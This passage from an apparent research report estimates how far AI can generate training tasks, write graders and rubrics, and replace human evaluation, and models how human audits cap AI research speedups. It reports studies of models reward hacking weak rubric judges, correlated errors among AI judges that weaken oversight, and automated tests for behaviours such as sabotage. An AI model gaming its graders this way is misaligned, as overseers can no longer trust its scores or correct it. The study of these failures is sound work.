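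Chu and colleagues' own method also trains the model that scores the solver's answers, so that the scores keep separating good answers from better ones. With this method, a 4-billion-parameter solver kept improving throughout the ten rounds they ran, gaining 9.5 points on tests with checkable answers and 11.2 on open-ended ones. When they left the scoring model unchanged, progress levelled off after about three rounds, but the solver still made 82% of the gain on checkable tests and 60% of the gain on open-ended ones. They stopped training when benchmark scores began to fall and reported the best version, so their results are probably a little optimistic.

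A shortage of training questions can also cause a plateau. *RemoteZero* (2026), a geospatial reasoning system, improved its test accuracy from 63.2% to 71.3% between its first and sixth rounds of training on a fixed set of questions, but progress had nearly stopped by the sixth. When the number of questions doubled at each stage, the system kept improving.

Liang and colleagues gained less from adding starting issues written by humans. With 101 issues, their system levelled off at 32.0% on SWE-Bench Pro. It reached 32.6% with 400 and 33.3% with 1,000, so roughly ten times as much human material added 1.3 points. The score on TerminalBench fell from 17.5% to 16.1%. These results are a reason for modellers not to assume that the number of usable tasks, or their value, grows in proportion to the number of starting examples.

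All these models are much weaker than the best ones. Top systems passed 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro, compared with about 32% for Liang and colleagues' solver. Generated tasks might help stronger models more, because those models would also write better tasks, or less, because the problems they still can't solve are harder to generate and check. The gains in *Absolute Zero* grew with model size, but the largest model tested had only 14 billion parameters.

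### What people still supplied

| System | Starting material | How it checks answers | Which tasks it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | No problems | Running Python code | Solver rarely succeeds, but not never |
| Huang and colleagues | No problems | The solver's most common answer | Solver's answers disagree |
| Wei and colleagues | Real projects, already installed | Tests that the model selects, plus fixed rules | Solver rarely succeeds, but not never |
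| Liang and colleagues | 101 real issues with tests and repairs | Existing tests | Teacher does better than the solver |
| Chu and colleagues | No problems | A ready-made scoring model, trained further | Solver's answers vary in quality |

People designed all these rules and made the base models and the benchmarks that measured the results. Human input therefore moved from individual tasks to the method that produces them. This saves many hours of human work when the task set is large, because a validity rule takes the same time to write whether it filters a hundred tasks or a million.

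When Wei and colleagues stopped rewarding the setter for difficulty and rewarded it only for passing the validity checks, the results hardly changed. They suspect the solver's success rate over a few attempts is too noisy for the setter to learn much from. The real projects and the instructions for damaging them made a clearer difference than the difficulty reward.

Human-made benchmarks are harder to do without. A setter that adjusts difficulty well keeps the solver's success rate about the same whether or not the solver is improving, so the rate can't reveal a plateau. Chu and colleagues could see that *R-Zero* had peaked only because they had outside tests. Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers from the wider field and found that in nearly all of them, the training signal was automatic but people still audited the outcomes.

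### How generated tasks go wrong

A task that nobody solves is the easiest fault to notice. Liang and colleagues examined 63 generated tasks that had all passed automatic checks, with a solver attempting each task four times. The solver failed every attempt on 47 tasks and passed every attempt on three. Only the other 13 (20.6%) produced the mix of successes and failures that their training method needs.

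The teacher solved 17 of the 47 at least once, so those were difficult but possible. The other 30 were either too hard for both models or impossible. Whether a task appears unsolvable also depends on the number of attempts. A solver that succeeds 10% of the time will fail four attempts in a row 66% of the time and eight in a row 43% of the time, but it will almost never fail 64 in a row. A laboratory can therefore make some apparently useless tasks usable by spending more on computing.

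A wrong official answer causes more damage, because it rewards the solver for mistakes. This is a particular risk when the solver's most common answer becomes the official one. *AERO* (2026) compared such answers with those of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, and by the fifth round of training only 35% agreed. DeepSeek-R1 makes mistakes too, so the true accuracy is uncertain, but agreement fell as the questions became harder. Finding these errors requires an independent solution, because the solver's own records would only show that it earned a reward for matching the official answer.

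Trivial tasks show up as success rates near 100%, or as one-line faults like those Wei and colleagues saw. Repetition is harder to detect. In *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) ran a modified version of *R-Zero* and found that the setter settled on a few problem templates between the first and second rounds. Standard measures of word overlap missed this because the wording still varied. *R-Diverse* (2026) gives two reasons why repetition gets missed. Checks within one batch can't detect that the setter has returned to problems from earlier rounds, and differently worded problems may exercise the same skill. Better measures compare the meaning of new problems with that of all earlier ones, or test how much a model can still learn from the new problems.

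The repetition limited the solver's improvement. After five rounds, the 8-billion-parameter solver averaged 39.4% on mathematics tests, barely above the 38.9% it had scored without training. When Dineen and colleagues blocked a random quarter of the setter's vocabulary in each batch, forcing it to vary its problems, the solver reached 43.8%. The same method made a smaller model worse, so the restriction needs adjusting for each model.

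A capable setter could also meet the difficulty target without teaching the solver anything. Wei and colleagues describe a test that passes at random 20% of the time, which would give the solver a suitable mix of passes and failures but nothing to learn from. A laboratory could catch this by grading the same repair several times. If the randomness depended on the exact text of the code, the laboratory would have to compare equivalent repairs instead. A setter might also keep writing longer multiplication problems, which are valid and would keep the solver's success rate near the target but teach only one narrow skill. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend using varied real material and not training setters long enough to discover such strategies.

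Tasks can pass every internal check and still be unlike the work that matters. One sign of this is that a model improves only on tests that resemble its training tasks. For example, Liang and colleagues' largest set of issues raised the SWE-Bench Pro score but not the TerminalBench score. Wei and colleagues' generated tasks also omit an important part of real repair work, because they give the solver exact tests instead of a written complaint. They use tests because software can't easily judge whether a written description is good. The solver still improved on real bug reports, but such tasks give it no practice in noticing when a request is incomplete, for example because a customer hasn't specified when a bill is due.

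### When AI drafts and experts approve

A laboratory could keep experts involved without asking them to write tasks. For example, an AI system would interview a billing manager about unusual cases, build a simulated office from her answers, and show it to her. Her answer about bills dated 31 January could determine the correct result for thousands of tasks.

Suppose she spends two hours on the interview, eight hours trying out the office, and 15 minutes checking each of 300 tasks. That comes to 85 hours, or 17 minutes per task. If she checks only 30 of the tasks, the total falls to 17.5 hours, or 3.5 minutes for each of the 300. The earlier worked example allowed 200 to 3,000 hours for building one environment, not counting the time to write tasks for it.

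These times are invented, and none of the systems above works this way. The closest is R-Few, which, according to Dineen and colleagues, uses light human supervision to stabilise setter-solver training. The approach's weakness is that an expert who approves a draft mostly reacts to what is in it. The manager would probably notice a wrong due date but might miss that no customer in the simulated office ever disputes a bill.

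### Usable tasks per human hour

To compare generated tasks with human-written ones, a modeller can count the tasks that survive each kind of rejection and divide by the hours people spent:

Usable tasks per human hour = (tasks generated × share valid × share at a useful difficulty × share distinct × share sound) / human hours

Each share applies only to tasks that passed the previous step, so a task with two faults is subtracted only once. The example below uses the only measured difficulty share above, which comes from a sample of 63 tasks. It assumes generated tasks have hidden faults as often as SWE-Bench Pro tasks do.

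| Step | Share kept | Tasks left | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | | 100,000 | Assumed |
| Pass automatic checks | 50% | 50,000 | Assumed |
| Have a useful difficulty | 20.6% | 10,300 | Liang and colleagues |
| Aren't near-copies | 50% | 5,150 | Assumed |
| Are sound when people check them | 70% | 3,600 | OpenAI's audit, assumed to apply |

Fewer than 4% of the generated tasks are usable, but most of the cost of the rejected ones is computing. Suppose each draft or attempt uses 500,000 tokens at $5 per million. Each usable task takes about 28 drafts and 55 attempts, so it would cost roughly $210, near the bottom of the $200 to $2,000 that laboratories pay for a task.

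Human hours depend mainly on how many tasks people check. Suppose two people spend a combined 3,600 hours over a year building and maintaining the generator. If people also spend 45 minutes on each of the 5,150 remaining tasks, the laboratory gets 0.48 usable tasks per human hour. In the low case of the earlier example, people took about 3.07 hours per task, or 0.326 tasks per hour before any discount for unsuitable difficulty. The generator therefore makes people only about 1.5 times as productive.

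Generating more tasks spreads the 3,600 hours over more of them, but checking time grows with the number of tasks. If each check takes 45 minutes and 70% of tasks are sound, the laboratory can get at most 0.93 usable tasks per hour, which is 2.9 times the human rate. In the earlier high case, where both writing and checking took much longer, the limit is 4.7 times the human rate.

If people check only a sample of 500 tasks, this limit disappears. A million generated tasks would give about nine usable tasks per hour, or 28 times the human rate in the low case, if the share of distinct tasks didn't fall, but it probably would because setters tend to repeat themselves. About 30% of the tasks in the training set would also be faulty, and nobody would know which ones. Whether a laboratory can accept this depends on how much those faults harm training and whether AI can find them.

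These discounts apply to tasks used for training. A task that every current model fails can still be useful for measuring future models, as long as someone has confirmed that it can be solved.

With the limits of 2.9 and 4.7, total human hours in the earlier low and high estimates of evaluation design would fall by factors of 2.1 and 2.6 respectively. If nobody had to write or check individual tasks, the factors would be 5.0 and 4.5, because people would still build environments, choose criteria and time experts. If AI also built the environments, the factors would rise to about 11 and 12. If waiting time shrinks in proportion to human hours, Amdahl's ceiling of ten from the earlier example would rise to 21–26 with human checks on every task, 45–50 without them, and 106–119 if AI also built the environments.

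## Estimating how far AI can write graders and set success criteria

The highest ceilings in the previous example assumed that people no longer checked individual tasks. That would work only if AI could write graders that stay accurate while a model trains against them. AI already writes and runs many graders, and experiments from 2025 and 2026 show how often they fail. There is less evidence on whether AI can choose success criteria. This is a separate problem because a grader that applies its criteria perfectly can still reward the wrong result if the criteria are poorly chosen.

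### What a score rests on

The table orders graders from the most to the least reliable.

| What the score rests on | What AI can do | What a person still checks |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Write the statement and the proof for a program to check | Whether the formal statement matches the original problem |
| Program tests | Write the tests and look for ways to cheat them | Whether the tests cover the behaviour that matters |
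| Measured outcome | Run the experiment and record a number, such as speed or cost | Whether a better number means a more useful result |
| Written rubric | Write a list of criteria and decide whether an answer meets each one | Whether the list is complete, and a sample of the decisions |
| Open-ended judgement | Score or compare answers without a list | Whether the scores agree with those of experts |

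This order is close to the ranking by Chen and colleagues in the first section. They call the link between reliable graders and stronger self-improvement a qualitative pattern across papers, not a measured law.

Mathematics shows how far AI can go with the best graders. Genewein and colleagues cite a batch of hundreds of AI-written manuscripts, many of them in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. This check doesn't establish that the formal statement matches the original problem. An AI system that leaves out a condition when translating a conjecture can produce a valid proof of a different theorem. A mathematician still has to read the statement, but it may be only a few lines long even when the proof runs to thousands.

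Tests and measurements cover more kinds of work. Genewein and colleagues also list faster methods for multiplying matrices and better chip circuits, where a program can measure the gain. But a number can improve without the result becoming more useful. Lambert (2026) points out in *Lossy self-improvement* that agents can reduce a model's prediction error on test data, but users don't always find the more accurate model more productive. He expects agents to do well at improving one number, but considers balancing many at once a very different skill.

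Chen and colleagues also classify systems by who or what validates each improvement: a person who reviews every change, a program whose results people audit, or the system itself with no human review. People still audit the results in almost all of the surveyed papers, and very few papers describe a system that rewrites its own evaluator without human review. The survey covers only published work, so leading laboratories may have gone further.

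### Using and writing rubrics

No program can check the answer for advice, writing and most office work, so researchers increasingly use rubrics. A rubric is a list of criteria, usually weighted. A model judges whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted sum of those judgements, as *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) explains. Suppose a rubric for a letter about an overdue bill gives five points for stating the right amount, three for explaining the charge and two for being polite. A polite letter with the right amount but no explanation earns seven points out of ten.

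Running such a judge costs little. In a small experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), judging all the answers over 50 training steps cost about $12. The trained model's average score on questions outside the training set rose from 0.756 to 0.795, though the higher score came from the best of ten checkpoints, which was selected using those same questions. Experts had curated the criteria, which averaged about seven per question.

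Models are much worse at writing the criteria. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,147 pairs of answers in which people had preferred one. Experts wrote yes-or-no criteria from each instruction, without seeing the answers. AI judges then had to pick the preferred answer with no rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, or with the experts' rubric. Random guessing would be right half the time.

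| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Experts' rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

More compute didn't close the gap between model-generated rubrics and expert criteria. Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy stayed at about 57% however many rubrics it generated for each question. With expert criteria, its accuracy rose from 75.4% to 85.3% as the number of criteria increased from two to eight.

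In one case, a user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The experts wanted the answer to ask for the rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so the judge preferred an answer that assumed 3%. This resembles the billing fault, where the bug report didn't specify which date the customer should see. The model also wrote poor rubrics for safety questions, where a good answer may be a refusal. Judges using model-written rubrics chose correctly in 25% to 39% of those pairs, compared with 89% to 95% for judges using expert rubrics.

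The problem is smaller in ordinary work than these figures suggest, because Zhang and colleagues favoured difficult pairs, such as those where the worse answer was longer or better formatted. The models were current in early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

A study from Meta found that AI can write good rubrics when it has source material to draw on. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) had a model read published papers and extract a research goal from each, along with ten criteria for a good research plan. Experts considered 84% of the criteria necessary. The model had an advantage because each paper already contained a solution. The experts also rated only the criteria the model wrote, so the 84% figure doesn't measure how many important criteria were missing. In *RubricBench*, the automatic methods recovered only 26% to 54% of the experts'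 criteria.

Goel and colleagues then trained a model to write research plans, with a copy of the original model as the judge. Experts preferred the new plans 70% of the time. They spent 225 hours on the study, with three 45-minute reviews for each of 100 goals. That is about two minutes per goal when spread across the 6,872 machine-learning goals in the training set. Writing a rubric by hand for each of those goals would take over 5,000 hours, at 45 minutes each.

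*RUBAS* (2026) compared model-written rubrics for agent safety with versions that people had revised. Scores followed broadly similar patterns with both, but the revised rubrics were generally stricter, mainly because people tightened criteria that were too vague or too easy to meet.

### Automated tests of behaviour

In 2022, Perez and colleagues used language models to write questions about model behaviour, and newer tools also run the conversations and score them. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes one such tool from Anthropic. A researcher specifies a behaviour, such as sabotage during a long task. AI agents then invent scenarios, play the user, simulate any software involved, and score how strongly the tested model shows the behaviour.

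Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to make tests for four behaviours and ran them on 16 models. Designing and generating the tests took only a few days. To check the method, they instructed ordinary models to behave in ten unusual ways, and Bloom distinguished the instructed model from the uninstructed one in nine cases. The exception was self-promotion, which the uninstructed model already showed about as often as the instructed one.

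They also labelled 40 transcripts by hand. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, ranked them much as people did, with a correlation of 0.86, where 1 means identical rankings. With so few transcripts, the true figure could plausibly be between 0.75 and 0.92. They had adjusted the judge's instructions after reading its mistakes, which probably helped Claude models more than others.

The researcher still has to decide which behaviour to measure and check that the sample scenarios test it. The results can also depend on which AI runs the conversations. For one of the unusual behaviours, the instructed and ordinary models differed by about six points on a ten-point scale when most AI systems ran the conversations, but by only one point when GPT-5 did. A laboratory that used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the behaviour was almost absent.

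### Training against an imperfect judge

A judge that makes few mistakes on ordinary answers can make many more once a model trains against it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical and science questions. They trained one version against a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another against a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different developers served as a reference panel.

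Before training, the weak judge gave credit that the panel's majority rejected on about 10% of all medical criteria, and the strong judge did so on about 5%. Mahmoud and colleagues then looked only at criteria the model had newly earned credit for during training. With the weak judge, the share of these credits that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% across both subjects.

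On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge improved for 200 steps and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with the strong judge kept improving. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a criterion, and in similar proportions, but the strong judge made about a seventh as many.

Suppose a judge passes 95% of good attempts and 5% of bad ones. If half of all attempts are good, 5% of the passes are mistakes. That share rises to 32% if one attempt in ten is good, and to 84% if one in a hundred is. When a laboratory moves on to harder tasks, fewer attempts are good, so a larger share of the same judge's passes are failures, which training then reinforces.

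Reward hacking thus creates demand for better graders. AI agents exploit weaknesses in the systems that score them, so a grader that was once good enough may need to be replaced as agents improve. A stronger judge takes more computing to run but doesn't add to the human evaluation share. People's time matters when no stronger judge exists. Goel and colleagues used a more capable model to check their training, and they note that developers of the most advanced models would need human experts for this.

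### The generation-verification gap

AI could supply its own training signal if it were better at judging answers than at producing them. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures this difference as the generation-verification gap. A model answers each question many times, scores its own answers and keeps the highest-scoring ones. The gap is the accuracy of the answers it keeps minus the accuracy of all its answers.

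Suppose a model gets 40% of its answers right and, when judging them, approves 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. About 57% of the approved answers are then right, so the gap in accuracy between the approved answers and all its answers is 17 percentage points. If it approved right and wrong answers equally often, the gap would be zero, and training on the approved answers would teach it nothing about correctness.

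To compare models of different ability, Song and colleagues divided the gap by the room for improvement. Here that is 17 out of 60 points, or 29%. On mathematics tests, this relative gap was larger for models trained with more computing, and the smallest models had no gap. That suggests larger models can do more of their own grading.

But the gap shrank to about zero after a model trained for a few rounds on answers it had selected. Larger models didn't take longer to reach that point. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) also predicts that improvement slows as the gap narrows.

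A model's ability to give itself useful feedback also depends on how difficult the problem is. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) used puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. A model with 4 billion parameters taught itself to get better at puzzles about two or three people, but couldn't give itself useful feedback on puzzles about six to eight. Models with at least 12 billion parameters came closer to matching the results of training with the correct answers.

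Song and colleagues tested models from 2024 and earlier, and kept the judging method fixed. In *J-Zero*, described in the previous section, a small model improved for ten rounds when its scoring model was also trained. A little outside checking can also help. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which models criticised their own work for ten rounds and changed it less and less. A single outside check in the third round led them to make substantial changes again. Nobody knows how much outside checking a self-improving system needs, so a modeller shouldn't assume either that the gap always closes or that AI can grade itself indefinitely.

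### Independent judges

Having three AI judges vote, so that they could catch one another's mistakes, was barely more accurate than using one in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026). The judges were GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from different developers. Each picked the better of two answers 91% to 93% of the time, and their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. If three judges with 92% accuracy made independent errors, their majority vote would be right 98% of the time.

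The reason is that the judges often failed on the same questions. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors. Hossain and colleagues convert this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

Equivalent judges = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

Here *n* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation (different from the ρ in the earlier speed-up formula). Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are worth about 1.4 independent ones. Adding more judges can't raise that number above 1/ρ, or about 1.8. The formula measures how much independent information the judges provide, not how accurate their vote will be.

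*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that more accurate models share more errors, as do models from the same developer. But Hossain and colleagues found that leading models' errors overlap about as much across developers as within one. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), specialised judging models also tended to make the same errors as general language models.

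Some of the overlap may come from faulty human labels, because accurate judges would all appear wrong on the same mislabelled pair. Adding weaker judges makes a group more diverse and can improve its decisions a little. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to six leading ones, the equivalent number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8, and the majority vote's accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. GPT, Claude and Grok alone were still more accurate, at 93.3%, but on a second set of answers, about safety, they scored 68.0% and the mixed group scored 71.3%.

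### Adversarial checking and human audits

*RubricArmor* (2026) uses an adversarial process to find and repair faults in model-written rubrics before the model being trained can learn to exploit them. It also describes Rubric Dropout, which randomly removes some criteria at every training step so that the model never trains against the same rubric twice. These methods use computing power instead of human hours, but an AI attacker may miss the same faults as the AI that wrote the rubric.

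Another option is to stop training before reward hacking does much damage. Goel and colleagues found that after about 120 steps, their training judge's scores kept rising but a stronger judge's scores no longer rose with them, so they used the model from step 100. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They compared how likely a model was to produce the same answers when it was given the rubric and when it was not. In training with a weak judge, this difference stopped shrinking at about the time real progress stopped. Stopping early prevents some harm, but the laboratory still needs a better grader to make further progress.

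People can audit a random sample of an AI judge's decisions. If they check 300 decisions and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. At 15 minutes per decision, this takes 75 hours, whether the judge made ten thousand decisions or ten million. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one decision in a thousand, they would have to check about 3,000 decisions, which would take 750 hours. They also have to include decisions on which the AI judges agree, because the judges also agree when they make the same error.

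Repeated audits can lower the ceiling on research speed considerably. Suppose the hypothetical laboratory from the earlier examples has people check 300 decisions in each of its 200 environments. Each check takes 15 minutes in the low case and an hour in the high case. Humans also choose the criteria and time people, and AI does the rest. The ceilings below start from the same human evaluation share of 10%.

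| Audits per year | Ceiling in the low case | Ceiling in the high case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 106 | 119 |
| One | 75 | 102 |
| Four | 40 | 72 |

If each new generation of models finds new weaknesses in the graders, the number of audits a year will grow with the pace of progress. The ceiling would then be lower than an estimate based on a single audit.

Audits also become less useful when experts disagree. Goel and colleagues compared a jury of AI models with the consensus of human experts and found an agreement score of 0.297, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The average preference across many plans was still informative, but a single disagreement with the jury doesn't show which side was wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel agreed with human graders about as well as human graders typically agree with each other. When people disagree that much, an audit can't establish that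 a judge's error rate is below 1%.

### Grading work beyond human ability

Reference answers and human audits both require people who can recognise a good answer, so neither method works when an AI system proposes a research plan that no expert can evaluate. Better judges may not help, because nobody could confirm that they were better.

Some goals don't need a reference answer. In prediction, for example, later events show which predictions were right. Suppose a system gives an event a probability of *q*, and its penalty is (1 − *q*)² if the event happens and *q*² if it doesn't. If the true chance is 70%, the average penalty is lowest when *q* is 0.7, so the system does best by giving the true probability, even if no person knows it.

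Testing AI systems on their predictions takes time and many questions. Suppose events have a true chance of 50%, and one system says 50% while another says 60%. The average difference in their penalties would take about 400 independent events to reach twice its standard error. A laboratory can predict the results of small experiments and check them within hours, but a forecast about next year takes a year to grade, even if the laboratory adds people or computers. Accurate forecasts also don't settle which outcome people should want.

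Zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, are another possibility. In chess and Go, the rules determine the winner, so programs can keep improving by playing each other long after surpassing every human player. Few useful tasks have such rules. Beating one opponent also doesn't show that a system would beat others. If the contest is a debate about a research plan, a judge still has to decide who won.

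Laboratories can also measure the result of the work itself, which is easier in parts of AI research than elsewhere. Goel and colleagues used rubrics for training partly because researchers can't let an AI learn medicine by trial and error on patients. Progress beyond human ability could therefore be much faster where results are easier to measure.

### A faulty grader or the wrong criterion

Better judges can't make up for a rubric that leaves out something important. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment with the strong judge, a panel of models using the rubric judged the trained model's answers better on 85.8% of questions. When the same panel compared answers without the rubric, it judged the *untrained* model's answers better on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate.

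In the rubrics studied, 90.2% of the weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a warning, and only 8.6% rewarded being correct or avoiding unwanted content. A laboratory could add more criteria against errors, but it is easier to list what an answer should include than every way it could mislead. Rubric writers may also not notice what is missing until a model has trained against the rubric. The judges without a rubric were also AI models, so human reviewers might prefer the untrained model less often.

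Even a complete rubric can serve the wrong goal. A company might ask an agent to collect every bill on its due date, and train it with a grader that measures this perfectly. If the company cares more about keeping its customers, stricter collection could do harm. More tests, judges or audits of the grader would not reveal this problem, because they would only check whether the agent was collecting bills on time.

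Chen and colleagues call this kind of failure "frame lock-in". They argue it is harder to detect than reward hacking or a loss of variety, which leave signs in data a self-improving system already collects. Noticing that a goal is no longer worth pursuing requires looking beyond the system's own criteria. An AI system could do this, but it would need information about what people want now and some reason to question its instructions.

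### Inferring criteria from past choices

People don't have to state every criterion, because many can be inferred from their past decisions. The billing company's old invoices would probably show whether it treats 28 February or 1 March as one month after 31 January. An AI system could find this rule and apply it to thousands of tasks, and a manager would only have to confirm it.

*RubricRAG* (2026) found that models given human-written rubrics for similar questions wrote rubrics closer to experts' own. Training on human rubrics also helped, while a few general examples brought only modest gains. Without such help, the models missed detailed clinical criteria. In *RubricBench*, the method that recovered the most expert criteria also started from broad categories chosen by people. Goel and colleagues found that some standards carry over between fields. A model trained on medical research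 goals scored 15% higher on machine-learning goals, according to a jury of AI models.

But past choices can include mistakes and may not cover new situations. Old invoices can't show how the company should charge for a service it has never sold, or settle a disagreement between the sales team, which wants lenient payment terms, and the finance team, which wants strict ones. An AI system could predict what the managers would decide, but the managers might still want to decide themselves.

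Choosing research directions is harder still. Chen and colleagues describe a test in which twelve leading models assessed 1,099 research proposals with known reviewer scores, and the models were consistently too optimistic. The models only had to judge whether each proposed project was sound. They didn't have to come up with research questions or notice when an old one was no longer worth answering, and Chen and colleagues know of no established way to measure those skills.

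A modeller should therefore count human decisions per new kind of work, not per task. If AI inferred criteria, routine decisions could take almost no human time, but people would still have to make decisions about new abilities, conflicts and changes of goal. If inferring criteria halved the hours the hypothetical laboratory spends on choosing criteria and timing people, its ceilings with four audits a year would rise from 40 to 49 in the low case and from 72 to 102 in the high case. The gain is smaller in the low case because audits take most of the remaining human time there.

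## Comparing scenarios with and without a cap

Research would reach the ceiling speedup of 40 or 102 only if everything except human evaluation took no time. To estimate the actual speedup, a modeller also has to specify how much faster the other work becomes, and then add the feedback from better AI.

The small model below combines these pieces as an illustration, not a forecast. Its starting values are round numbers from the ranges estimated so far, and the useful results are the differences that come from changing one assumption at a time.

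A round of research originally takes 100 days. People spend 10 of them on evaluation design, a human evaluation share of 10%, and everything else takes 90. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.5, so the two times add up as in Amdahl's law. AI then makes the other work 100 times as fast, cutting it to 0.9 days.

### Five cases

| What happens to evaluation design | Days of evaluation per round | Days of other work | Overall speed-up |
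|---|---|---|---|
| People do it as before | 10 | 0.9 | 9.2 |
| AI makes each evaluator five times as productive | 2 | 0.9 | 34 |
| AI does it 100 times as fast, and people spend a day on audits | 1.1 | 0.9 | 50 |
| AI does it 100 times as fast, without people | 0.1 | 0.9 | 100 |
| People do it, and each step of progress needs twice as much | 20 | 0.9 | 4.8 |

The other work is equally fast in every row, yet the best case is 21 times as fast as the worst.

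Making evaluators five times as productive would be a large gain by present standards. In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers said that AI tools made them about three times as fast (the median answer), but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. They estimated the increase in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. If evaluators became 2.5 times as productive, research would run about 20 times as fast instead of 34. The survey covered technical work in general, so evaluators' gains could be larger or smaller. In the earlier example of generated tasks, people who still checked every task could become at most 2.9 to 4.7 times as productive.

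In the audit case, AI writes the tasks and graders, but people spend 10% of the original effort checking them. The checking takes one day, which halves the speed of research from 100 times the original to 50 times.

Evaluation could also become more demanding, for example because stronger models find more ways to cheat or need longer tasks. The last row assumes a one-time doubling. Suppose instead that the evaluation needed for each step doubles each time the other work speeds up tenfold. Research then peaks at about 3.5 times its original speed, when the other work is about 14 times as fast. When the other work is 100 times as fast, research has slowed to 2.4 times its original speed.

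### The rising cost of audits

A laboratory that audits less finishes each round faster, but more of its targets may be faulty. Suppose AI does all the other work, including writing the targets, and the laboratory must choose whether to spend a full day or a tenth of a day on human audits each round.

| Speed of AI's work | Round with full audits | Round with light audits | Extra progress per round that full audits must bring |
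|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 11 days | 10.1 days | 9% |
| 100 times | 2 days | 1.1 days | 82% |
| 1,000 times | 1.1 days | 0.2 days | 450% |

Full audits are easily worth the time in the first row. If reward hacking would otherwise waste a tenth of each round's progress, preventing it raises progress by 11%, more than the required 9%. In the last row, audits would have to make each round 5.5 times as productive to be worthwhile. A laboratory that cares only about speed will therefore cut its audits as AI gets faster, unless the harm they prevent grows just as quickly.

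It might grow that quickly, because harder tasks raise the share of failures among the answers a judge passes. The comparison also leaves out the chance that light audits let through a fault that harms several later rounds. The calculation shows only that an audit schedule that suits today's pace may seem very burdensome later.

### Where acceleration ends

So far the 100-fold speed-up has been assumed, with no cause given. In a takeoff it would come from better AI, which supplies more research labour and so produces still better AI. Let *s* now stand for the growth of AI labour. Human evaluation stays fixed, and AI does all the other work.

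When AI labour grows by another 1%, research speeds up by less than 1%, because part of each round doesn't get any shorter. The size of the gain is AI's share of marginal research value:

AI's share = (0.9/*s*)/(0.1 + 0.9/*s*)

This is the fraction of each round that AI's work still takes. It starts at 90% and falls as *s* grows. Benjamin Jones proves a similar result for a laboratory that can move money between people and machines. In that result, machines' share of spending replaces this fraction, and it falls as machines improve.

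Growth accelerates only while the strength of the feedback loop is above 1. If loop strength is proportional to AI's share and starts at 1.5 with a share of 90%, it falls to 1 when the share reaches 60%. At that point, AI labour has grown sixfold and research runs four times as fast.

The starting strength of 1.5 is an assumption. The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, with a gain of 9% against a threshold of 15%, implies a strength of only about 0.6 today. The 1.67 used here is within Chan and colleagues' range of 1.2 to 1.9 for fully automated research.

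The next table shows the effect on growth, calculated with the equation from Chan and colleagues. β is the rate at which improvements become harder to find, and the table uses a value of 1, close to their average. In the last column, evaluation speeds up along with everything else, so loop strength stays at 1.67.

| AI labour, *s* | AI's share | Loop strength | Research speed | Growth rate of AI labour, relative to the start | Growth rate without the cap |
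|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1.50 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 82% | 1.36 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 60% | 1.00 | 4.0 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 30 | 23% | 0.38 | 7.7 | 1.0 | 9.7 |
| 100 | 8% | 0.14 | 9.2 | 0.4 | 22 |

After self-sustaining acceleration ends at *s* = 6, AI labour keeps growing and research keeps getting faster, approaching a ceiling of ten times its original speed. The growth rate, however, peaks at 1.7 times its starting value and then declines, returning to that starting value by the time AI labour has grown 30-fold.

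Suppose AI labour initially grows at a rate that would double it in a year. It then takes 6.3 years to grow 100-fold with the cap and 2.1 years without it. At a constant growth rate, it would take 6.6 years, so the early acceleration and later slowdown in the capped scenario almost cancel out. The next 100-fold increase would take about 300 years with the cap and five weeks without it. Neither figure is a believable prediction, because nobody would leave evaluation unchanged for three centuries, and uncapped growth would soon hit limits that the model leaves out. But they show how far two scenarios can diverge when they differ only in how they treat a tenth of the original work.

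An early surge can also fade if each advance makes the next one harder. Jones points out that, in this case, a jump in AI's abilities raises the growth rate more at first than in the long run for results that normally improve by a steady percentage each year.

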